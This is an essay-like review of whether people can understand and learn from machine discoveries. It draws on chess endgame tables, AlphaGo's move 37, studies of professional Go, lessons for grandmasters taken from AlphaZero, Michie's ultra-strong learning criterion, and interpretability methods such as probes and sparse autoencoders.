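People can at least read how the model approached a design, because it writes out its reasoning and code, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes as drawing on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. However, a sensible reason for a design does not show why it worked. About nine in ten candidates failed, even though specialised programs had helped to select them. Anyone who understood why the successful ones attached should have been able to rule out many of the failures beforehand.

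### What it takes to understand a theory or a model

De Regt illustrates his test for understanding with the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without solving an equation, as the test requires.

The explained detectors pass this test. A physicist who has followed the argument about the two outputs can tell that, without the mirror, laser light would come out of both. Two of the three explained designs use that extra light. AlphaFold does not pass the test. Biologists can sometimes guess what a mutation will do from chemistry they already knew, but otherwise they have to run the program. The result also depends on the scientist's skills, so a radio pattern that means nothing to engineers today might make sense to better-trained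 ones.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways a machine could help people gain scientific understanding. It can act as a microscope, showing them things they could not otherwise observe. It can inspire them by producing something surprising, which they then explain themselves. Or it can be an agent that has understood something and can teach it to people. Krenn and colleagues knew of no machine that had done the third.

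AlphaFold has mostly been a microscope, and the detector search has been a source of inspiration. To count as an agent, GPT-6.2 would have to teach people something they could then use on new proteins. It gives reasons, which might make it look like an agent, but that is not enough.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that how much people can learn from a model usually depends less on its opacity than on how much evidence connects it to the thing they want to understand. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. The networks are equally opaque, but doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the first network can add to what they understand. There is no comparable evidence linking faces to sexual orientation,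 and the second network may be picking up on hairstyles or camera angles.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is true only for a weak kind of understanding. A network may help people learn which things go together, but to explain why, they need to understand the network too.

AlphaFold seems to support this reply, because thousands of measured structures connect its predictions to real proteins, yet biologists still cannot explain folding. Sullivan could answer that those measurements are of finished shapes, and that very little evidence connects AlphaFold to the process of folding. Comparisons like Mehta's are an attempt to supply some. Sullivan's answer is a good one, but it doesn't work for the radio chips. Their link to the world is very strong, because engineers know the equations and have measured the circuits, but they still can't say why a pattern works. Good evidence seems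 necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

### Theories that nobody can follow

All these machines worked on problems that people had set. Several writers in 2026 worried about what would happen if machines produced the theories as well. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that science could end up with theories that predict experiments extremely well but that no human can understand. Scientists would be unable to argue about these theories, extend them or tell when they stop working, and might even need AI to explain them.

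Jeannot considers the objection that most people have never understood advanced theories. He replies that specialists have, whereas a theory built entirely from a machine's concepts might be beyond everyone. His reply is fair, but this has not happened in the cases so far. AlphaFold predicts very well but offers no theory for people to fail to understand, and physicists explained the detectors mostly through effects they already knew. Needing an AI to explain a theory would also not be so bad if people could check the explanation by using it to predict something new.

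In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter is more concerned that useful discoveries will go unused because nobody can interpret them well enough. He compares them with metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although nobody fully understands how it works. But metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and a machine's discovery might have no such history.

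The comparison is less worrying than Carter suggests, because clinical trials could justify using a drug discovered by AI, as they do with lithium. But Carter is right that people would at least need to know what the drug is, how to make it and whom to give it to. He proposes public collections of AI findings, and AI systems that specialise in explaining discoveries instead of making them. These explanatory systems would be most useful when something goes wrong, for example if a drug harms a few patients and doctors need to work out who else is at risk.

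Shalyt and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that trying to make discoveries understandable could slow science down. AI systems might invent mathematics that they can share with each other but cannot explain to people. If so, stopping to explain each step would waste time.

They do not think this removes the need for explicit theories. When a prediction is wrong, scientists can only retrain a black-box predictor, but with a theory they can ask which of its assumptions to give up. Some of the greatest advances in physics began that way. Simple theories can also improve the machines, because a network with known laws built in needs less data and works better on unfamiliar cases.

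The detector project suggests that explaining a machine's results can slow discovery very little. The physicists explained some of the results after the computer had finished its search, so explaining them did not delay the search. Simplifying one design halved its sensitivity, but the physicists still had the original. Explanation would slow discovery much more if people insisted on understanding every result before a machine could build on it. Biologists have not insisted on this in protein folding. They use AlphaFold's structures every day while they continue to debate the funnel and foldon accounts of how proteins fold.

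## What chess and Go players learned from stronger machines

Chess players have had perfect answers without explanations since the 1970s. An endgame table covers every position with a particular small set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. It gives the result with best play and how many moves that takes. Programmers build a table backwards:

1. They list every position in which Black is in checkmate.
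2. They find every position from which White can move to one of those. White wins these in one move.
3. They find every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position White is already known to win.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, getting further from mate each time, until no new positions turn up.

Anyone with an endgame table can win a won position by always choosing the move that leaves the shortest win. Building the table requires no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*.

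### Two bishops against a knight

The tables soon contradicted the textbooks. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described a fortress near a corner of the board, in which a king and knight seemed to hold out against a king and two bishops. Players considered the ending a draw until 1983, when Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories published results from a table showing that the bishops win from almost every position. Capturing the knight or giving mate can take them up to 66 moves, according to *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013).

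The AI researcher Donald Michie tested whether an expert could learn from perfect play. His subject was John Roycroft, a leading authority on endings, though not a master. Roycroft had made no mistakes when researchers tested him on the easier ending of rook against knight. He prepared for the two-bishop ending first with only twelve sample lines from Thompson's table, and later with unlimited access to it. For any position he could look up the best moves and how long the win would take, but not why a move was best. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he never mastered the whole ending but achieved at least partial mastery.

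Roycroft divided one of the longest wins into five phases. In the first three, White frees a trapped king or bishop, drives Black out of the centre and into the fortress, and then forces Black out of the fortress for good. The fourth phase takes more than 20 moves. Roycroft could say that it ended with Black's king near a corner, but he could not explain the play that led there, which he described as having an "excruciating slowness and mystery". In the fifth phase, which covers the last dozen moves, Black loses the knight.

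The researchers next tried queen against two bishops. Roycroft wrote to thirteen masters and analysts, enclosed a perfect 71-move win, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the difficulty had awed the rest, but some may just have been busy.

The three who replied disagreed about the basic structure of the win. One saw no special phases. Another compared White's king and queen to a shepherd and dog, and put the breaks between phases at moves 10 and 43. The third put them at moves 5, 24 and 60, but wondered whether the phases were real or invented by people. He suspected that no pattern would tell a player which manoeuvre to use when. He recognised only manoeuvres that players already knew, but noted that he might have missed new ones because they were unfamiliar.

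Even so, he thought it was useful for players to have learned from the table that the ending is usually a win. He expected them to play on in positions where they would once have agreed a draw.

Michie's group hoped programs could supply the missing concepts. One of them, CIGOL, processed two positions that were illegal because the kings stood too close together. It proposed a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted its user to name it. The user typed "adjacent". The demonstration was neat, but the task was only to recognise illegal positions with a king and rook against a king, which is easy for people.

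People did more of the explaining themselves. John Nunn, a grandmaster and one of the thirteen, published three books between 1992 and 1995 that used the tables to analyse more than twenty endings. He expected explanations to keep improving.

### Wins of more than 500 moves

With seven pieces on the board, the longest wins seem to follow no plan that anyone can state. In 2012 programmers at Moscow State University found a position with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight in which White needs 549 moves to force mate. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), White promotes the pawn to a knight after only six moves, and the real difficulty comes afterward.

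A reader who saw the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves would have trouble putting them in order. Black's pieces look freer after 400 moves than after 200. White's king visits 52 of the 64 squares, and Black's king goes to the edges, the corners and back to the centre with no obvious purpose. The decisive position arises suddenly after move 508, with Black's king near the middle of the board. Haworth considers such lines the hardest to explain in chess terms.

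A short program can generate the whole table from the rules, so the table isn't patternless in the way Chaitin found the digits of Ω to be. It is more like Wolfram's rule 30, where simple rules produce behaviour that nobody knows how to predict without working through the steps. There might still be a shortcut that nobody has found.

The table also gives the quickest win, which can be harder to learn than a player needs, since any win would do. A slower win might follow an orderly plan. Physicists made a similar trade with one of the gravitational-wave detectors, which they could explain only after giving up half of its sensitivity. Few people have a reason to look for a slower win, because under the usual rules a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so nobody could win most of these positions in a real game.

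It is also unclear how quickly the longest wins grow as pieces are added. Some people had expected wins of more than 1,000 moves with eight pieces. By 2022, the longest win Marc Bourzutschky had found in eight-piece endings without pawns took 584 moves.

### Move 37

Go has far too many possible positions to list in a complete table. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

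In the second game AlphaGo played Black. On move 37, counting both players' moves, it placed a stone diagonally next to a white stone on the right side of the board, which players call a shoulder hit. They normally use it against a stone on the third line from the edge, to stop it expanding towards the centre. This white stone was on the fourth line, so Black's stone went on the fifth. Professionals had long thought that a shoulder hit there gave the opponent too much territory along the side, and some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

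*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. It could estimate this because it had trained partly on human games. It played the move anyway because its search rated the move more likely to win than the alternatives.

Players later explained move 37 in terms they already used. White gets safe territory at the side, but the black stone gains influence over the centre, where it supports Black's stones in other parts of the board. That influence is worth more than the old rule of thumb implied. From this explanation, players can learn what the move is for and get an idea of where to look for similar ones. But they still need good judgement or a program to decide whether, in a new position, the influence gained from a fifth-line shoulder hit outweighs the territory it gives the opponent.

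Ke Jie, then the world's top player, drew a much gloomier conclusion after a later version of AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him saying that computers show humans to be "completely wrong" about Go, and that nobody had touched even the edge of the truth. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat that version 89–11.

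### What changed in professional Go

Ke Jie's remark was an exaggeration. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared professional Go players' moves with those of KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice.

The data were more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own best move. For example, if its own move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player had given up three percentage points. A smaller loss meant a higher-quality move.

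Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence of moves different from any earlier game in their data. If the first nine moves had occurred before in that order but the tenth made the sequence new, the novel move was number 10. They subtracted this number from 60, so games with earlier novel moves scored higher.

Go players' quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Their novelty scores had been slowly falling, because each year's games leave fewer early sequences untried, but these also jumped after AlphaGo.

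Before AI, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which cut the difference to about 0.09. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, so the results do not show that novelty by itself makes players better.

The improvement probably comes from AI. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have left the soldiers less time to practise, but the timing of the improvement also suggests that AI was the cause. In another study the paper describes, by Choi and colleagues, play began to improve only once a strong free program was available in 2017.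 The gain reached about two percentage points within two years and then levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Cheating might explain a little of the rise. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) mentions reports of players secretly using programs, particularly as matches moved online during the pandemic. But the rise began years before the pandemic, so cheating cannot explain most of it.

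### New ideas or remembered moves

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved simply by memorising what the programs play. When they left out every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line had also improved, although a player who had memorised only that line would not know how to answer the departure. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21.

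These tests rule out only the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players play one program's best line from memory until it ends. Players used several programs, so a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still have been memorised as KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Serious players also prepare answers to an opponent's likely departures from the best line.

The later moves are the best evidence that players learned something more general, but memorization could also explain them. Much of Go consists of local sequences in the corners, which players learn by heart and use in many different games. The board position as a whole can be new even when the player has often studied the corner where the next stone goes with a program.

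The novelty score is similarly limited. It counts what is new in records of professional games, so the first professional to copy a machine's opening gets credit for a new idea. Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also became novel earlier in the game, which suggests that players were not only copying. But no analysis of game records could fully separate players who understand a move from those who only remember it, because the records don't include the players' reasons.

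Go players chose moves on authority long before AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised a popular eighth move in 1996. The move had a respectable record, but it soon vanished from professional play. A machine that beats everyone has at least as much authority, so adopting its moves is weak evidence that players understand them.

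Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on how professionals open. People caused a much bigger upheaval in the early 20th century, when many new openings appeared. This finding and the jump in novelty can both be true, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves of each game, where there are only a few sensible choices. AI could have changed a great deal between moves 3 and 60 without changing the first two.

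The history of Go gives some support to the argument from likeness, the idea that machines and people form similar concepts. Researchers replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero and found that the players' moves matched the program's more and more often as the games became more recent. The match rate rose steeply after 2017, when people could study such programs. Copying cannot explain the earlier part of the trend, since the players had no such program and AlphaGo Zero's method uses no human games. The players and the program apparently found some of the same good moves independently.

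### Why players still lose

No human can now beat the best programs at chess or Go. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, takes this as a warning for mathematics. He accepts that players learned quite a few tricks from the machines, but says that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, cannot understand what the chess program Stockfish does or why. Jeannot says more cautiously that grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's choice in a complex position, and that they trust the engine because it wins. Jeannot's claim fits the record better, since players did find an explanation for move 37.

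Losing to a machine is also poor evidence that it has ideas people cannot grasp. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. One of its wins looked so subtle to him that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. But Deep Blue judged positions by rules that people had written with help from grandmasters. It won largely because it could apply those rules to some 200 million positions a second, so a person who understood every idea in the program would still have lost.

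Modern programs have learned their own ways of judging positions, so their advantage may include ideas as well as speed, but game results cannot show how much each contributes. Stronger evidence would be a case where strong players studied a machine's moves for years, with every incentive to succeed, and still could not explain what it was doing or predict its next move. The 549-move ending comes closest, but hardly anyone has had a reason to study it, and no one has offered players more than the moves themselves. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of whether a teacher could help players understand more, by giving grandmasters lessons in concepts taken from inside AlphaZero.

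## Experiments in teaching people what machines have found

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three criteria for programs that learn from examples. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also state what it has learned in symbols, for example as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it can teach what it has learned to a person, who then does better than someone who studied only the examples.

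King argues that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation measurable, and that AI systems built to do science should aim to meet it. The criterion tests what people can do after a lesson rather than whether they liked it. But it covers only part of understanding, because someone can apply a rule correctly to new cases without knowing why the rule is true.

### Hard to find but easy to learn

When Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues wrote *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), they knew of no earlier attempt to show that a program met the ultra-strong criterion. To measure understanding, they adapted school reading tests, in which children study a passage and answer questions about it. In their version, people briefly study a set of rules and then classify new cases without seeing the rules. The score is the share of cases they classify correctly.

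The rules are logic programs. One of the paper's examples looks like this in English:

- X is p of Y if X is p1 of some Z, and Z is p1 of Y.
- X is p1 of Y if X is the father or the mother of Y.
- John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother.

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's scores depended on how complicated the rules were and on the use of meaningless names in them. With such names, John is "p" (grandparent) of Harry because he is "p1" (parent) of one of Harry's parents. A learning program can invent a useful intermediate concept like "p1" but has no ordinary word for it, which is why the program CIGOL asked its user to supply the name "adjacent".

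In the second experiment, a program called Metagol learned the definition of a relation from examples. People who had only the examples could not work out the relation, but people who were shown Metagol's definition could apply it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some concepts are hard for people to find but easy to understand once someone explains them. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also hard to find and quick to explain.

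The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, because Metagol outputs its conclusions as logical rules, a form people designed for their own reasoning, while a neural network stores what it learns only as weights.

### Correct rules that made people worse

A correct explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming cells. A player wins by holding three cells on the same island or three with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, but with the cells arranged differently.

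A program learned how the first player can force a win, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. In noughts and crosses, a "pair" is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rules are then:

1. If you can complete a line, do so.
2. Otherwise, look for a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
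3. Otherwise, look for a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that lets you make two pairs on your next turn.

For example, suppose you have the top-left corner and your opponent has the middle of the top row. You take the centre, and your opponent has to block the diagonal at the bottom right. You then take the middle of the left column, which threatens both that column and the middle row.

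An earlier program, MIGO, had learned to win without counting pairs. Its rule for winning in two moves was, in effect, to make a move after which your opponent can't win immediately and can't stop you from winning on your next turn. This rule is just as correct, but it requires you to imagine every reply, which counting pairs lets you skip.

People given suitable explanations did significantly better than people who learned alone, and people given unsuitable ones did significantly worse. Ai and colleagues describe a "cognitive window" that an explanation has to fit, meaning that its rules must be short enough to learn and usable without holding too many steps in mind. Explanations did harm when learners had too many possibilities to search through and the rules gave them no shortcuts.

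A strategy may therefore be useless to people until someone finds a form of it that helps them.

### Lessons for grandmasters from AlphaZero

AlphaZero doesn't output rules, so researchers have to look for its concepts among the numbers inside it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many familiar human concepts there. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

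AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer's list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

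They found candidate concepts in four steps:

1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had also considered.
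3. A computer looked for a concept that scored higher in the chosen continuation than in the worse ones at every step. Since a good plan may also work by avoiding something, they also looked for concepts that scored lower.
4. Among the concepts that fitted, the computer chose the one with the smallest total weight. This usually leaves most entries at zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers.

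Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were 2, 5 and 1 after a good move and 2, 1 and 3 after a bad one. A concept based only on the second number would score 5 for the good move and 1 for the bad one, so it might capture what was good about the move. The real layers had up to 16,384 numbers, and each concept had to fit many such comparisons.

Many of the candidates were ideas people already knew, or fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions that illustrated the concept. As the pupil, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the pupil on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Pupils trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This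 stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

They then tested for novelty by running grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

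A concept can pass the novelty test even if some people already know it, because the test shows only that the concept is less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's, and a grandmaster could know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many parts of the concepts were familiar, and say that the new element was often how AlphaZero combined them or when it applied them.

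### What the grandmasters learned

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The split of puzzles between the first and last sets was random. Nobody described the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

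| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to attack a knight. Black drove it away with a pawn, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour had drawn out a pawn move that weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would have lost if Black's pawn had not moved.

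The second published puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues can explain each plan, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. He may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet state, or something more general.

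Priming is the obvious alternative explanation. After seeing a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero, a player may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. A better answer would have been a control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, like those used to train the comparison networks, but the study had no such group.

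The numbers are also small. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

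The filters also limit what can be concluded, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had learned from a small set of examples. Their success therefore does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6% figure does not show that most of it is out of reach either, since many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or not general ideas. The study is evidence that people can learn some of the knowledge that AlphaZero has and they lack, but the study could not have found an idea that no one can learn.

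The grandmasters might also have learned more from a better lesson. They had limited time and could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, which would show them why those moves fail.

### Passing a discovery from person to person

For a community to keep an idea, others have to learn it from the few experts who learned it first. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine's strategy would persist after the machine was gone.

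Researchers recruited 1,155 people online to play a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by links. Each player made ten moves along the links, and each move added or subtracted points. Players saw only the links leading out of nodes they had visited. They could earn 200 points a move by going back and forth between the right nodes, for a total of up to 2,000. But players who accepted three losses of 50 points at the start could reach links worth 400 points each, and using these for the remaining seven moves would bring their total to 2,650.

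People tend to avoid early losses, so the better strategy was very hard for them to find. A small neural network found it after about five minutes of training.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines. Everyone in the first generation learned alone. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. On four networks, they watched their teacher's moves, copied them and then tried for themselves. They then played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from their moves.

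In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that started with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. People in all 15 of these groups learned the strategy at first, but six groups had lost it by the last generation.

Every network in this game was new to the player, so a memorised solution would have been useless, unlike a memorised move in Go. When asked to describe their strategy after their lessons, about 40% of players in the groups that started with machines wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, compared with about 2% in the other groups. One explained that taking "a hit early" lets a player make the most of the remaining moves.

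But most did not describe the strategy, and its benefit shrank. The groups that started with machines outscored the others by about 405 points in the first generation of learners and by about 229 in the last.

A discovery is more likely to survive when more people try to learn it. Suppose, for simplicity, that each learner can watch someone who knows the strategy but has only a 10% chance of picking it up. With eight learners per generation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%, so the strategy has only about a 10% chance of lasting four generations. With 80 learners per generation, it would almost certainly last that long. Having too few learners could be a problem in difficult mathematics, where only a few people may be in a position to learn a new argument.

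People also need to recognize which strategies are worth learning. Brinkmann and colleagues ran a simulation in which learners copied either the best player they could see or someone at random. When they copied at random, the machines' discovery almost never survived. Players in the game could choose easily because they saw everyone's score, but a new scientific concept doesn't come with a score.

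### Discoveries that people can and cannot keep

Brinkmann and colleagues classify discoveries by how hard they are to make and how hard they are to pass on. People can make the easy ones without help. Machines can change human knowledge most by making discoveries that people would almost never make but can learn. If a discovery is too hard to learn, people cannot preserve it themselves and may come to depend on the machine. They count AlphaFold as such a discovery because it has so far not given people new intuitions about proteins.

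Biologists have AlphaFold's predictions, but nobody has turned what the network learned into lessons and tested whether biologists can learn from them. A short lesson may not exist, or nobody may have found it yet, so calling this knowledge unlearnable seems too strong.

In the pilot studies for the game, people's success depended heavily on the lesson and the task. In an early version, only four of ten people could reproduce the better strategy, even with written instructions. When the best strategy required an exact number of losses, people struggled to learn it in the time they had. Over ten rounds of pilots, the researchers simplified the strategy, improved the lessons and removed networks on which accepting losses brought no benefit. In the final pilot, nine of twenty people copied the strategy without a mistake.

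People could learn the general idea of accepting losses now for larger gains later in some versions but not in others. The samples were tiny, and the researchers changed the task as well as the teaching, so the pilots don't show that better teaching would have been enough. But the final experiment typically took people less than 14 minutes, and failing to learn something in that time is very weak evidence that people could never learn it.

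The researchers used the pilots to adjust the game until people could not find the strategy alone but could learn it from a demonstration. The experiment shows that discoveries like this exist and can outlast the machine that made them. Because the researchers adjusted the game this way, it can't show how common they are among machine discoveries. The grandmaster study can't show this either, for much the same reason.

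### Explanations written by language models

In earlier tests of Michie's criterion, experts wrote templates to turn a program's rules into lessons, which takes work in every new field. Language models could do this much faster, so *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from lessons that language models write.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as it can. With eight equally likely faults, a test that divides them four and four always leaves four, while a test that divides them one and seven usually leaves seven. The even split provides one bit of information, and the uneven one provides about 0.54 bits on average. The researchers used this measure to score people's choices.

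A learning program worked out the strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models put the rules into plain English and combined the results into explanations. Three models, two of which had helped write the explanations, then rated them. The researchers checked the highest-rated quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons. This check was necessary because some highly rated explanations for one lesson ignored the structure of the circuit.

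The trial compared 40 people who learned without explanations, 62 who read the models' explanations and 42 who read short ones written by experts. All of them practised with feedback, then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks, so even the experts' explanations did not significantly help. Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this subgroup, readers of the experts' explanations did clearly better on circuits than both other groups, while readers of the models' explanations did no better than people who had none. Because the analysis was exploratory and the subgroup small, this is only weak evidence.

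The trial is also a limited guide to what language models can do now. The explanations came from models available in early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models are far more capable. People read a fixed text and could not ask questions about the parts that confused them, which Tao and Kerr do when they discuss mathematics with a model. People also already knew the strategy, so the trial did not test whether a model can teach something that no one knew before.

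The ratings may be the more useful result. The models acting as judges preferred the new explanations to the experts' templates from the earlier experiments, even though only the templates had helped people learn. Ai and colleagues note that the new explanations were longer and that the judges did not mark them down for being too complicated for the task.

The same mistake would be easy to make with the long AI-written accounts of the Riemann proof. A model's opinion that an account is clear would be weak evidence that mathematicians can learn from it. A better test would be to give mathematicians a related problem that the account does not solve, and see whether those who have read the account do better than those who have not.

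## Reading ideas out of trained networks

Schut and colleagues could give grandmasters lessons only because they had first found candidate concepts among AlphaZero's internal numbers. According to the argument from inspection, people can always find concepts this way. This is difficult because, for each chess position, AlphaZero's network produces thousands of unlabeled numbers at the end of each of 20 layers.

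### How researchers look inside

A probe tests whether a layer contains information about something people can already label. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record the layer's numbers, and look for a weighted sum that predicts the label. If the same weighted sum also predicts the label for new inputs, the layer holds that information in a form that is easy to read, though the network may not use it.

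Networks often spread one idea over many numbers and use each number for several ideas, so studying the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites a layer's numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Each entry is called a "feature". Researchers look at which inputs make a feature nonzero and guess what it stands for. If a feature of a language model is nonzero only in passages about bridges, they might name it "bridges".

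Such labels can mislead. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features matched something recognisable in the input but had little effect on what the network did. The features also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the autoencoder.

Circuit tracing follows how neurons or features in one layer affect those in the next, from the input to the output. To test a suspected route, researchers change or delete one part of it and see whether the output changes as they predicted. This test gives better evidence than a probe because it can show that the network depends on that part.

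### How a small network adds

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those answers and did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too, so it must have learned a general method.

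The method they found treats each number as a direction on a circle, described by the cosine and sine of its angle. On an ordinary clock, it would add 10 and 3 like this:

1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines and sines are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1).
2. Two identities from school trigonometry give the direction of the sum. The first is cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866. The second is sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, which gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.
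3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own direction and the direction from step 2. The score is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.866 for 12 and 2, and −1 for 7. The highest score wins.

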